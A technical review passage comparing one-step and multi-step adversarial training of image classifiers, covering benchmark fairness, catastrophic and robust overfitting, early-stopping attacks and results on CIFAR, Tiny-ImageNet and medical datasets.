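NuAT and LIET both use a one-step attack. NuAT also penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images. Pan describes the method as collecting these differences for a whole batch in a matrix and measuring the matrix's size by the sum of its singular values. LIET removes label information during training, which should make label leaking harder.

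Under AutoAttack, these two methods came within half a point of PGD with weight averaging and took about 40% as long to train. Plain FGSM was 13 points behind PGD. All three faster methods take a single gradient step, so most of the difference between them comes from the rest of the training procedure.

One-step methods do not always save much training time. GradAlign, a one-step method, took 80% as long as PGD on CIFAR-10. On Tiny-ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes, it took ten hours and PGD took eight. The fastest method on CIFAR-10 was FGSM-RS-CS, a random-start method with an addition meant to make training converge more smoothly. It trained in 30 minutes and reached 48.64% accuracy under AutoAttack.

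### Which PGD result is the fair comparison

In the table, PGD with weight averaging scores 6.2 points higher than plain PGD under AutoAttack. NuAT, LIET and N-FGSM all clearly beat plain PGD, but none beats PGD with weight averaging.

Pan and Yao write that they applied weight averaging to every method, but they also report a separate PGD result without it. Judging by their memory measurements, the one-step methods probably had weight averaging and plain PGD did not. On CIFAR-10, training used 1.39 GB with FGSM, N-FGSM and averaged PGD, but 1.30 GB with plain PGD. The difference was also 0.09 GB on Tiny-ImageNet, where training needs more than three times as much memory. Extra copies of the network's weights would take up the same space whatever the size of the images. Pan's later paper supports this explanation, since it attributes the benchmark's FGSM score to the averaged weights.

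The fair comparison is therefore with averaged PGD. Plain PGD also did worse in this benchmark than elsewhere. Teymourian and colleagues, whose SORA method adapts the step size, trained a similar network with PGD-10 for 30 passes and got 46.15% accuracy under AutoAttack. Gowal and colleagues gained at most 1.5 points from averaging weights, so the lack of averaging may not explain the whole 6.2-point gap.

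In the benchmark, NuAT and LIET combine a one-step attack with other changes to training, while weight averaging is the only addition to PGD. The results show that a well-designed one-step method can nearly match a basic multi-step method, but they don't isolate the effect of taking one gradient step instead of several.

### Choosing a checkpoint before the collapse

FGSM's score of 37.28% depends on the choice of checkpoint. When Pan repeated the FGSM training with the benchmark's recipe, all three runs collapsed around pass 20 of 100. This score therefore probably comes from a network saved fairly early in training, which would also explain why FGSM has the lowest clean accuracy of all the methods. In Teymourian and colleagues' experiments, FGSM-trained networks of a similar size scored 0.00% under AutoAttack.

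A checkpoint chosen by PGD-10 accuracy can still have collapsed. ELLE, a one-step method that encourages the loss to stay close to linear, averaged 50.74% accuracy under PGD-10 but 32.46% under AutoAttack, where the standard deviation across three runs was 25 points. The AutoAttack figures are consistent with two networks at about 47% and one at about 3%. Yet all three must have scored above 45% under PGD-10, because the spread there was so small. The failed network scored well under PGD-10 because its gradients misled the ten-step attack.

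Pan had the same problem with two networks that collapsed. Their clean accuracies were above 92% and they scored about 25% under PGD-50, but only 7.5% under AutoAttack. One of them kept a high PGD-10 accuracy on the held-out images until the end of training, so a rule based on that measure could not have detected the collapse.

### How close the best one-step methods come

The ranking of LIET and averaged PGD on CIFAR-10 depends on the test attack. LIET is ahead by 1.8 points under PGD-50 but behind by 0.5 under AutoAttack. Switching from PGD-50 to AutoAttack lowers accuracy by 6.0 points for LIET, 5.3 for N-FGSM and 4.5 for NuAT, but only 3.7 for averaged PGD. Testing with PGD alone would therefore have overstated how well one-step training compares with averaged PGD. Mild gradient masking could cause this pattern, as could a network that resists attacks on the cross-entropy loss better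 than attacks on the other loss that AutoAttack uses.

The next table compares AutoAttack scores on all three datasets. It includes Pan's one-step method with weight resets.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% |
| NuAT | 50.10% | 14.41% | 10.20% |
| FGSM-PGI | 49.89% | 26.29% | 19.55% |
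| LIET | 49.99% | 26.64% | 19.88% |
| Pan's method with resets | 50.45% | 27.15% | 20.47% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% |

LIET's lead of 0.11 points over averaged PGD on Tiny-ImageNet is within the variation between runs. Its accuracy on clean images was also lower on every dataset, by 1.7 points on CIFAR-10, 7.2 on CIFAR-100 and 3.3 on Tiny-ImageNet. One-step training matched PGD's robustness there partly by giving up clean accuracy.

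NuAT did worse than plain FGSM on the two harder datasets. Pan's method includes the same kind of penalty, and Pan found that the penalty's weight has to change with the dataset. The method scored 11.2% on CIFAR-100 with the weight that worked on CIFAR-10. It scored 27.15%, 0.25 points above averaged PGD, with about a third of that weight and a stronger penalty on the differences for each image.

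The choice of settings might explain that lead on CIFAR-100, but Pan's resets cannot, because they never triggered there. Pan compared the AutoAttack scores of more than a dozen settings, apparently on the same test images used for the final result. Keeping the best of many settings tends to overstate a method's accuracy slightly, and several settings close to the chosen one scored below averaged PGD. This is less likely to explain the lead of 0.7 points on Tiny-ImageNet, because the only other penalty weight Pan lists for that dataset failed badly and changing the second penalty made little difference. On CIFAR-10, where the resets did matter, Pan's method and averaged PGD were practically equal, though Pan's method took about an hour to train and PGD took about two.

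Chao Pan, who designed two of the best one-step methods, also co-authored both the benchmark and LIET, and so helped set the conditions of the comparison. There are some safeguards. The code and results are public, and for the later paper Pan took the other methods' scores from the benchmark instead of retraining them. The near tie with PGD also does not depend on Pan's methods. FGSM-PGI, which another research group developed, starts each attack from information about earlier gradients and came within about 0.6 points of averaged PGD under AutoAttack on all three datasets.

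### Other datasets

Teymourian and colleagues, a different group, compared SORA with other methods on six datasets, including TissueMNIST and PathMNIST, two collections of small medical images. They trained SORA with the same settings throughout. The table shows AutoAttack scores for PreAct ResNet-18.

| Training method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | TissueMNIST | PathMNIST |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.04% | 0.42% |
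| FGSM, random start | 42.48% | 0.00% | 0.12% | 1.03% |
| N-FGSM | 43.95% | 21.75% | 48.15% | 1.90% |
| SORA | 43.83% | 21.56% | 47.06% | 35.54% |
| PGD-2 | 42.30% | 20.72% | 46.75% | 40.84% |
| PGD-10 | 46.15% | 22.88% | 48.56% | 50.70% |

PGD-10 training gave the most robust network in every column. On CIFAR-10, N-FGSM was 2.2 points behind it, similar to the 2.7-point gap between N-FGSM and averaged PGD in the FastAT Benchmark. SORA and N-FGSM both did better than PGD-2 on the first three datasets, although PGD-2 uses an extra gradient step. An extra step therefore does not guarantee a more robust network if the one-step method uses noise or step sizes well.

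That result reversed on PathMNIST. SORA was the only one-step method in the table that resisted AutoAttack at all, and it was 5.3 points behind PGD-2 and 15.2 behind PGD-10. Teymourian and colleagues think the dataset is harder because its images have finer textures and its classes are closer together. They searched for better settings for the other one-step methods, but either no setting worked well on PathMNIST or one that did performed much worse on other datasets such as CIFAR-10. They acknowledge that multi-step training may be the better choice when compute is not a major constraint.

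On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, SORA scored 18.56%, N-FGSM 15.52% and FGSM 0.00%. Each score comes from a single run, and the comparison does not include a PGD-trained network.

Multi-step methods can fail too. TRADES, which trains on clean images and penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, scored 46.50% on CIFAR-10, slightly better than PGD-10. On PathMNIST with a standard ResNet-18, it scored the same 18.64% on clean images and under every attack, in all runs. A network that assigns every image to the same class would produce this result. PGD-10 training did not fail this way in these experiments.

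### Larger networks

Some one-step methods collapsed on a larger network. When Teymourian and colleagues replaced PreAct ResNet-18 with the larger WideResNet-28 on CIFAR-10, accuracy under AutoAttack fell to 0.00% for both random-start FGSM (from 42.48%) and ZeroGrad (from 43.05%). NuAT nearly matched PGD-10 on the smaller network, with 45.90%, but scored 7.13% on the larger one.

When training did not collapse, the one-step methods gained about as much from the larger network as the ten-step PGD-10 did. N-FGSM gained 1.3 points, SORA 1.1 and PGD-10 1.0. On CIFAR-100, the gains were 2.0, 2.2 and 2.3 points, respectively.

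Small changes in the network can matter as much as its size. With a standard ResNet-18, NuAT averaged 18.60% on CIFAR-10, with a standard deviation of 19 points between runs. Pan and Yao got 50.10% with the same method and type of network, and a standard deviation of 0.18 points. Their longer training, weight averaging and choice of checkpoint may explain the difference. A one-step method that scores well in one benchmark may therefore not work with another training recipe.

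Teymourian and colleagues also tried a small vision transformer, which processes an image as a sequence of patches. On CIFAR-10, even plain FGSM training did not collapse, and it scored 21.91%, close to PGD-2's 22.21%. But these networks classified poorly, with clean accuracies of 38% and 46%, because transformers usually need much more data. On PathMNIST, the transformer scored 8.02% with FGSM, 25.74% with SORA and 43.09% with PGD-2, so the CIFAR-10 result does not show that transformers are generally safe from collapse.

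### Larger perturbation limits

The experiments so far used a perturbation limit of 8/255. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* reports that plain FGSM training on CIFAR-10 collapsed about halfway through the 30 passes at this limit. At 24/255 in the same setup, it collapsed by the third pass.

The paper's remedy is to add an upper bound on the worst loss to the training objective. The method, called interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel value x with the interval from x − ε to x + ε. Every layer then turns the intervals it receives into new ones that are wide enough to contain all possible outputs. The least favourable outputs in the final intervals give a loss that no perturbation within the limit can exceed:

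attacked loss ≤ highest loss in the box ≤ interval loss

One version of the method, Exp-IBP, minimises a mixture of the two outer quantities:

(attacked loss)^(1−a) · (interval loss)^a, with a between 0 and 1

If a is 0, this is ordinary adversarial training. Increasing a gives more weight to the upper bound, which also covers perturbations that the attack misses. The intervals usually contain many outputs that no image in the box could produce, so too much weight on the bound lowers accuracy. Computing the interval loss takes about as much computation as two forward passes.

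At 24/255, adding such a term to N-FGSM training prevented collapse and gave higher accuracy under AutoAttack than PGD-5 training, with less computation. Five steps are not many at such a large limit, so a longer training attack might have done better. At smaller limits the benefit was less consistent, and Exp-IBP matched or beat PGD-5 in only some settings. However, with a shallower network and longer training, minimising the interval loss alone, without any training attack, beat PGD-10 training at large limits on CIFAR-10.

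### Changing only a few pixels

The attackers in these benchmarks may change every pixel a little. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025), in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing*, studied an attacker who may change only a few pixels, but by any amount. On CIFAR-10, they allowed changes to 20 of an image's 1,024 pixels and tested with Sparse-AutoAttack, a set of attacks designed for such limits. A network trained on a one-step sparse attack scored 0.0%, while one trained on a 20-step attack scored 36.2%.

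The one-step attack failed mainly because it perturbed the wrong pixels. After an ordinary collapse, perturbations along the FGSM direction can still fool the network if they are smaller than those used in training. Zhong and colleagues scaled down the one-step perturbations for their collapsed network, but its accuracy never fell below 69.1%, compared with 77.5% on clean images and 90.4% on full-size perturbations. Changing the perturbation's size was therefore not enough to reveal the network's weakness. Random starts did not prevent the collapse, and neither GradAlign nor an adaptive step size solved the problem.

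Sparse attacks also make the training loss less smooth. A slight change in the weights can move the most damaging perturbation to entirely different pixels, so the direction of the next weight update can change abruptly. Zhong and colleagues smoothed the loss with the TRADES objective and with soft labels, which replace all-or-nothing labels with a running average of the network's earlier predictions. They also added noise to the images, as N-FGSM does.

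| Training on CIFAR-10 | One step | 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Basic sparse adversarial training | 0.0% | 36.2% |
| TRADES objective | 31.0% | 61.7% |
| TRADES objective, soft labels and noise | 63.0% | 65.5% |

One-step training with all the additions beat 20-step training that used the TRADES objective alone. The same additions also improved 20-step training, which kept a lead of 2.5 points, so the first comparison can make a one-step method look better than multi-step training. The one-step version took 50 minutes and the 20-step version more than five hours.

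The gap between the two full versions was wider on a 100-class subset of ImageNet, where the attacker could change 200 pixels. One-step training scored 72.4% after 44 hours, and 20-step training scored 77.8% after 360 hours. In both comparisons, the longer attack gave a more robust network when the other techniques were the same, but training took six to eight times as long.

In a further experiment on CIFAR-10, with a training limit of 40 pixels, even basic 20-step training collapsed when the attack always ran all 20 steps. Stopping the attack as soon as the network misclassified the image prevented the collapse, although accuracy still fluctuated considerably.

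## Experiments that weaken the training attack or stop training early

Years before the sparse-attack experiment of Zhong and colleagues, researchers had tried stopping the attack early in ordinary PGD training. Some used weak attacks only at the start of training, while others chose when to stop the attack separately for each image. Several reported better accuracy on both clean and attacked images, which would mean that full-strength PGD does harm. But much of the gain in robustness shrinks or disappears under better test attacks.

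### Measuring how far an attack has converged

Wang, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *On the Convergence and Robustness of Adversarial Training*, proposed a way to measure how well an attack has done its job. Their measure, the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), estimates how much further the loss could rise if it were a straight line around the attacked image. Let x be the clean image, x′ the attacked image and g the gradient at x′. Then

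FOSC = max over z in the box of (z − x′) · g

To compute it, split z − x′ into (z − x) and (x − x′). Only (z − x) depends on z, and its best value is the one FGSM uses, ε times the sum of the absolute gradient entries. This gives

FOSC = ε‖g‖₁ − (x′ − x) · g

FOSC is never negative. It is zero if the gradient is zero, or if every pixel with a non-zero gradient has reached the edge of the box in the direction that raises the loss.

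In the one-pixel example, FGSM ended at 8, where the slope is −0.5, so FOSC is 8 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.5 = 8. PGD ended at the peak, where FOSC is 0. BIM alternated between 2 and 4, which have the same loss, but FOSC is 0.6 at 2 and 1.2 at 4. FOSC therefore shows whether an attack has converged, but not how far its loss is below the maximum. It is also zero at a low peak when a higher peak exists elsewhere in the box, and close to zero when gradient masking makes the gradient vanish.

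FOSC tracked attack strength on real images. Wang, Ma and colleagues trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-10, attacked the test images and sorted them into 20 groups by FOSC. The lower a group's FOSC, the lower the network's accuracy on it and the higher its loss.

They then varied the step size and number of steps in the training attack. With 20 steps, step sizes of ε/2 and ε/4 gave the most robust networks, and these attacks also had the lowest FOSC. With a step size of ε/6, increasing the number of steps from 10 to 40 hardly changed robustness. Twelve steps of this size can cross the full width of the box, 2ε, so further steps could strengthen the attack only a little. This agrees with the plateau that other researchers found after five to ten steps.

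### Weak attacks at the start of training

During PGD training, FOSC was much lower after 10 passes over the data than after 60 or 100. Wang, Ma and colleagues suspected that the network was overfitting to strong attacks early on, so they replaced PGD with FGSM for the first 20 of 120 passes. The final network was more robust, although the paper shows the size of the gain only in a graph. PGD also converged better late in training than it did without the change, with FOSC below 0.1 on more than 35% of examples, up from less than 30%.

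The swap probably did not weaken the attack much. In the FGSM run that Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked, FGSM was nearly as effective as PGD for the first 22 passes. The low FOSC early in training also suggests that the loss is nearly linear, in which case one step does about as well as ten.

The paper's main method weakens the attack in a more controlled way by stopping PGD on each image as soon as FOSC falls to a threshold, which starts at 0.5 and decreases to zero over the first 100 passes. The table compares this method with ordinary PGD training and with curriculum adversarial training, an earlier method that increases the number of steps. C&W, an attack by Carlini and Wagner, uses the gap between class scores instead of cross-entropy.

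| Network | Training | Clean | Under PGD-20 | Under C&W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight-layer | PGD | 66.31% | 40.02% | 36.33% |
| Eight-layer | Curriculum | 72.40% | 40.12% | 35.77% |
| Eight-layer | Gradual schedule | 72.17% | 42.40% | 37.26% |
| Wide ResNet | PGD | 87.3% | 45.8% | 46.8% |
| Wide ResNet | Curriculum | 77.43% | 46.06% | 42.28% |
| Wide ResNet | Gradual schedule | 85.03% | 48.70% | 47.27% |

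The gradual schedule improved robustness under PGD-20 by 2.4 points on the small network and 2.9 on the wide one, but under C&W by only 0.9 and 0.5 points. The small network's largest gain was 5.9 points of clean accuracy. The PGD baseline for the wide network comes from the paper by Mądry and colleagues. Wang and Zhang got 47.6% under PGD-20 with the same settings, which would reduce the wide network's gain from 2.9 points to 1.1.

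Wang, Ma and colleagues also proved a convergence result that explains why a weak start need not hurt. After T weight updates, the average squared gradient of the worst-case training loss is at most

4σ√(LD/T) + 2B²c/μ

Here c is the largest FOSC that the attack leaves, σ measures the noise from random batches, and D is how far the initial loss lies above its minimum. L and B describe how smoothly the loss changes, and μ measures how sharply it curves downwards inside the box. More training shrinks only the first term, so eventually the attack has to converge well. But the proof assumes that each box has a single peak, and Mądry and colleagues found many peaks in their restart experiment.

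### Curriculum adversarial training

Cai, Du and colleagues (2018), in *Curriculum Adversarial Training*, proposed increasing the number of attack steps during training. Training starts on clean images, then uses a one-step attack, then a two-step attack, and so on, up to seven steps on CIFAR-10. A step is added when accuracy on held-out images has not improved for ten passes. A k-step attack starts at the clean image and uses steps of ε/k, so it is a form of BIM that can just reach the edge of the box.

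They added two techniques, batch mixing and quantisation. Batch mixing trains on attacks of every length used so far, because networks lost their resistance to earlier attacks as training went on. In one run on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers, accuracy under the six-step attack fell from almost 100% to below 10% two stages later. Quantisation rounds each pixel of a test image to one of 16 levels before the network classifies it.

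The complete method reached 69.27% worst-case accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 46.18% for PGD training. An image counted as correct only if the network resisted every attack in a set that included PGD with up to 100 steps. Results for a ResNet-50 show where the improvement came from:

| Training | Without rounding | With rounding |
|---|---|---|
| PGD | 45.39% | 46.27% |
| Curriculum | 41.09% | 62.78% |
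| Curriculum and batch mixing | 2.85% | 65.93% |

Without rounding, the curriculum lowered robust accuracy by 4.3 points, and adding batch mixing left the model with almost no robustness. Rounding then raised accuracy by 63 points without changing the training.

Gradient masking is a more likely explanation than Cai and colleagues' argument that rounding leaves the attacker few images to choose from. The output of rounding stays flat between jumps, so its gradient is useless. The attacker still has many images to choose from, because the 16 levels are about 16 apart on the scale from 0 to 255, and a change of 8 can move almost any of the 3,072 pixel values to a neighbouring level. Cai and colleagues also note that other researchers had easily broken quantisation when it was a network's only defence.

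The retest by Wang, Ma and colleagues, shown in the earlier table, supports this view. Compared with PGD training, the curriculum changed accuracy under PGD-20 by at most 0.3 points. It lowered accuracy under C&W, with a drop of 4.5 points on the wide network.

Schedules that gradually raise the perturbation limit have done no better than a constant limit. In *Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training*, Pang, Yang and colleagues (2020) increased the limit from zero to 8/255 over the first 10, 15 or 20 passes on CIFAR-10. Accuracy under AutoAttack was 48.44%, 48.17% and 48.48%, compared with 48.51% with the constant limit. Clean accuracy rose by at most 0.3 points.

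*Instance adaptive adversarial training* (2019) gives each training image its own perturbation limit. On CIFAR-100, training a wide network with the same full-strength limit for every image before switching to individual limits raised accuracy under PGD-1000 from 13.71% to 24.36%. It also lowered clean accuracy from 75.48% to 68.80%, so starting at full strength mainly shifted the balance between robustness and clean accuracy.

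### Friendly adversarial training

*Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2020) proposed friendly adversarial training, which stops the attack soon after it succeeds. The attack, PGD-K-τ, takes at most K steps. It checks the network's prediction before each step, and once the prediction is wrong, it takes τ more steps and stops. With K = 10 and τ = 1, an image that first fools the network after three steps gets one more step, while an image that never fools it gets all ten. Setting τ equal to K gives ordinary PGD.

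The method addresses a problem that Zhang and colleagues call cross-over mixture. They argue that full PGD pushes images far across the decision boundary, into the regions of other classes, and that a network can hardly fit both those images and the clean ones. To show this, they trained a small network on two CIFAR-10 classes and projected the outputs of its seventh layer onto two dimensions. The two classes overlapped heavily under PGD-20 but much less when the attack stopped at the first error.

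However, they had first trained this network only on clean images. Such a network has little resistance, so a long attack can move images unusually far. The overlap is also how a high loss appears inside a network, and the goal of training in the min-max problem is to reduce that loss.

The theoretical argument is an upper bound on the share of images that some perturbation within the limit can make the network misclassify:

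share of vulnerable images ≤ average clean loss + average of ℓ*

If the box around an image contains misclassified points, ℓ* is the smallest loss among them plus a small margin. Otherwise it is the largest loss in the box. The bound requires a loss of at least 1 wherever the network is wrong. A vulnerable image then adds at least 1 to the right-hand side even at its lowest-loss misclassified point, so the bound does not need the maximum loss and is tighter than one that uses it. But training on a tighter bound does not guarantee a more robust network.

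Stopping the attack early also reduces how strongly difficult images affect the weights. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient with respect to the true class's logit has magnitude one minus that class's probability. This magnitude is 0.55 if the attack stops when the probability is 0.45, and 0.98 if the attack continues until the probability is 0.02. The smaller gradient alone could raise clean accuracy at some cost to robustness.

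In tests on two networks, Zhang and colleagues found that clean accuracy fell steadily as τ increased, while robust accuracy rose and then levelled off at about τ = 2. The table shows their results for wide networks on CIFAR-10, all tested at a limit of 8/255. The figures for PGD and TRADES without early stopping come from earlier papers.

| Training | Training limit | Clean | Under PGD-20 | Under C&W |
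|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 8/255 | 87.30% | 45.80% | 46.80% |
| Friendly | 8/255 | 89.34% | 46.13% | 46.82% |
| Friendly | 16/255 | 87.00% | 49.86% | 48.65% |
| TRADES | 8/255 | 84.92% | 56.61% | 54.47% |
| Friendly TRADES | 8/255 | 86.60% | 55.98% | 54.29% |
| Friendly TRADES | 16/255 | 84.39% | 57.12% | 54.36% |

At the same training limit, stopping early raised clean accuracy by about 2 points and barely changed robust accuracy. Robust accuracy rose more only when the limit was doubled, which erased the gain in clean accuracy. Early stopping did make the larger limit usable, since ordinary PGD training largely failed at limits above about 15/255.

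The results are less favourable under AutoAttack. Pang and colleagues retested the method on a ResNet-18. They allowed one more step after the first error at each of two points in training and kept all other settings fixed.

| Training attack | Clean | Under PGD-10 | Under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PGD | 82.52% | 53.58% | 48.51% |
| Stopped early, τ raised at passes 40 and 70 | 86.52% | 52.65% | 46.6% |
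| Stopped early, τ raised at passes 40 and 100 | 86.56% | 53.22% | 46.04% |
| Stopped early, τ raised at passes 60 and 100 | 85.67% | 52.90% | 45.96% |

Clean accuracy rose by 3 to 4 points, but accuracy under AutoAttack fell by 1.9 to 2.6. Accuracy under PGD-10 fell by less than a point, so testing with PGD-10 alone would miss most of the lost robustness.

On the *RobustBench* leaderboard, the network of Zhang and colleagues scores 53.51% under AutoAttack, slightly above the 53.08% of a TRADES network of the same size. Its clean accuracy of 84.52% suggests that it is the TRADES version with the doubled training limit, so the score is weak evidence about early stopping. A similar method, developed independently and listed as *Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Progressive Hardening*, scores 50.72% with a network of the same size, and its clean accuracy is 86.84%.

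Later methods adapt the attack in other ways. LAS-AT (2022) learns its attack strategy during training and scores 56.26% on the leaderboard with the same type of network, 3.2 points above TRADES. But a method that perturbs the network's weights during training reaches 56.17%, so a score at this level does not require an adaptive attack. More recent methods, such as SORA (2026), have mostly adapted the attack to prevent collapse.

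### The size of robust overfitting

Most of the early comparisons share a weakness, which is that the result depends on when training stops. In PGD training, robust accuracy on test images usually peaks and then declines while it continues to rise on training images. Cai and colleagues saw this in 2018, when their PGD-trained network peaked at about 45% and then got worse. Rice, Wong and Kolter named it robust overfitting in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* and found it on every dataset they tried:

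| Dataset | Perturbation limit | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 | 61.0% | 54.4% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 56.8% | 48.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 28.1% | 21.4% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 37.3% | 14.5% |

The losses on the first three datasets, between 6.6 and 8.2 points, exceed nearly every gain from weakening the attack. With early stopping, PGD training also matched TRADES, then among the best methods. On the same wide network and under the same PGD-20 attack, it scored 57.7%, against a reported 56.6% for TRADES. Rice and colleagues found that TRADES also depended on early stopping and lost 6.5 points when training ran to the end.

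The 57.7% is also well above the 48.70% from the gradual schedule and the 49.86% from friendly adversarial training at the doubled limit. Early stopping cannot explain the whole difference, because the training recipes differed in other ways. Pang and colleagues found that a slightly different weight decay alone can lower robust accuracy by more than 7 points. The more than twenty published recipes they compared used weight decays from 0.0001 to 0.0005.

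Researchers can choose when to stop training by using held-out training images instead of the test set. Rice and colleagues held out 1,000 CIFAR-10 training images and kept the network that did best on them under attack. Its accuracy under attack on the test images was 53.1%, compared with 53.3% for the best network from any point in training.

### What reduces the decline

None of the usual remedies for overfitting worked as well as stopping early. At the end of training, robust accuracy was 47.0% with the best penalty on large weights, 51.2% with a random square of each image masked out, and 50.9% with pairs of images blended. Wider networks reached a higher peak robust accuracy, but it still declined afterward.

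Extra data was the exception. Rice and colleagues added 500,000 originally unlabelled images, with labels from an ordinary classifier. The best robust accuracy was 59.8%, 6.7 points above early stopping alone. But robust accuracy fluctuated so much late in training that it averaged only 52.9% over the last five passes, so this method also needs a carefully chosen stopping point.

The learning rate largely determines when the decline begins. In *Balance, Imbalance, and Rebalance*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2023) found no decline when they kept the learning rate constant. Whenever they reduced it, the decline began soon afterwards, and larger reductions caused larger declines. They argue that a lower learning rate lets the network memorise individual attacked images. To test this, they saved attacked training images that the network misclassified at pass 60 and tried them again later. Under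 a constant learning rate, the network still got more than three quarters of them wrong after pass 150, but after a reduction it got most of them right.

Memorising these images can make the network misclassify new ones. Suppose PGD adds dog-like patterns to a cat photograph and the network learns to label the result a cat. It may then associate those patterns with cats, which makes real dogs easier to misclassify. Consistent with this, when PGD often turned images of one class into another during training, the network later misclassified more test images of the second class as the first.

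Wang, Li and colleagues compared several remedies by training PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 for 200 passes over the training data. The first two columns show results for the checkpoint with the highest accuracy on held-out images under PGD-20.

| Training | Clean, best | AutoAttack, best | AutoAttack, final |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.61% | 47.51% | 42.31% |
| PGD with weight averaging | 83.50% | 49.89% | 43.83% |
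| Teacher's soft labels and weight averaging | 84.06% | 49.82% | 49.37% |
| ReBAT | 81.86% | 51.13% | 51.22% |
| ReBAT++ | 78.71% | 51.49% | 51.39% |

Weight averaging raised the peak by 2.4 points, but the averaged network still lost 6.1 points by the end of training, because the average eventually included weights that had already deteriorated. Soft labels nearly removed the decline. These labels come from another trained network, the teacher, and give some probability to the wrong classes.

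Wang, Li and colleagues propose ReBAT, which reduces the learning rate less sharply and penalises differences between the outputs of the current network and those of a copy with averaged weights. ReBAT++ also raises the perturbation limit after the learning rate drops.

### Features that classes share

The 2025 paper *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* explains the decline differently. Some features help to recognise several classes, as wheels do for cars and trucks. A wheel helps separate a truck from eight of the other nine CIFAR-10 classes, but it also raises the score for cars. Early in training, when the loss is high, using wheels lowers it. Later, most of the remaining loss comes from confusion between similar classes, so training reduces the weight on shared features, although they still help on new images.

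To measure this, Wei, Guo and Wang calculated how much each feature in the last layer contributed to the score of each class on attacked test images. They compared these contributions for every pair of classes and added up the positive cosine similarities. For PGD training at a limit of 8/255, the total was 16.7 after ten passes, 25.6 when robustness peaked and 9.0 at the end. With soft labels from a teacher, the total changed little after the peak. After catastrophic overfitting in one-step training, it was 2.1.

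A small model with three classes shows why an attack penalises shared features more. Each class has one feature of its own and shares one with each of the other two. Every feature that is present has mean m and standard deviation s, and the attacker can change each feature by ε. A linear classifier puts weight w on own features and v on shared ones, and training maximises its smallest average lead over the competing classes, minus a penalty λ(w² + v²)/2. The best weights are

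w = (m − 2ε)/λ
v = (m − s/√π − 2ε)/λ, or zero if this is negative

The extra term appears because the closest competitor is the class against which the shared features help least. The smaller of two random values has a mean of m − s/√π. With m = 1 and s = 0.5, the shared weight v reaches zero at ε = 0.36, while the weight w on own features stays positive up to ε = 0.5. Yet the paper proves that increasing v up to w always makes correct classification under attack more likely in this model, and that smoothed labels keep v positive at larger ε.

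The model describes the weights at the end of training for different limits, but it doesn't explain why they change during one run at a fixed limit. The measurements on real networks are correlations, and memorisation could lower the similarity between classes as a side effect. The two explanations are compatible, since a network that memorises individual images has less need for features that several classes share.

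### Do stronger training attacks make the decline worse?

The answer depends on whether "stronger" means a better search or a larger perturbation limit. Wang, Li and colleagues varied the training attack from no attack to PGD-25 with a limit of 20/255. The decline grew until the limit reached about 10/255 and then shrank. They raised the number of steps together with the limit, so this experiment cannot separate the effect of a better search from that of a larger limit. Their explanation is that a small limit leaves few misleading patterns to memorise, while a large one makes the attacked images too hard to memorise.

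*Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* also reports smaller declines at large limits:

| Training limit | Best robust accuracy | Final robust accuracy | Similarity, best | Similarity, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 47.8% | 42.5% | 25.6 | 9.0 |
| 12/255 | 38.7% | 34.1% | 18.9 | 8.7 |
| 16/255 | 31.3% | 28.1% | 17.5 | 8.4 |

The decline shrinks from 5.3 points to 3.2, but the peak falls by more than 16 points. On this account, the decline is smaller for a network trained at a large limit because the network never learned to use shared features as much.

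There is less evidence about the effect of a better search at a fixed limit. The networks that Cheng and colleagues trained on PGD-7 and PGD-10 had almost the same gap between training and test accuracy, so three extra steps did not make overfitting noticeably worse. But the comparison covers only a small difference in strength and does not show how far each network's accuracy had fallen from its peak.

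Strengthening the attack late in training can reduce the decline. Wang, Li and colleagues raised the perturbation limit in training from 8/255 to 10, 12 or 16/255 after the learning rate dropped, and increased the number of attack steps in proportion. With a limit of 12/255, the weight-averaged network scored above 57% under PGD-20, compared with 55.05% for weight averaging at the original limit. A limit of 16/255 lowered robustness.

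This benefit nearly disappears when other changes already control the decline. ReBAT++ differs from ReBAT mainly in its larger limit late in training. On CIFAR-10, the larger limit raised the best AutoAttack score by 0.4 points and lowered clean accuracy by 3.2 points. On CIFAR-100, it lowered the best AutoAttack score from 27.60% to 27.49% and clean accuracy from 56.13% to 52.44%.

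## Retests with stronger attacks

Wang and Zhang found two large attack steps nearly as good as seven small ones. In the same paper, they reported that a network trained with their one-step method, bilateral adversarial training, reached 63.7% accuracy under PGD-100 on CIFAR-10, compared with 47.2% for the network they trained on PGD-7. AutoAttack later lowered the one-step network's accuracy to 26.93%.

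### A one-step method that also changes the labels

Bilateral adversarial training perturbs both the image and its label. The image attack starts at a random point and takes one step towards the most confusing class, which is the wrong class with the highest probability. The label attack then moves part of the true class's target probability to the wrong classes, with almost none going to the most confusing one. With Wang and Zhang's CIFAR-10 settings, the true class keeps a target probability between 0.5 and 0.9. If the network assigns equal probability to all the wrong classes, the label change is ordinary label smoothing.

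The method was designed to make the gradient with respect to the image small, in the expectation that gradient-based attacks would then fail regardless of the number of steps. But such attacks also fail under gradient masking, so their failure alone does not show that the network is robust.

Most of the improvement came from the labels. The table shows accuracy under PGD-20 for networks trained at a perturbation limit of 8.

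| Training attack | Ordinary labels | Perturbed labels |
|---|---|---|
| One step towards the most confusing class | 43.4% | 55.3% |
| PGD-7 | 47.6% | 53.2% |

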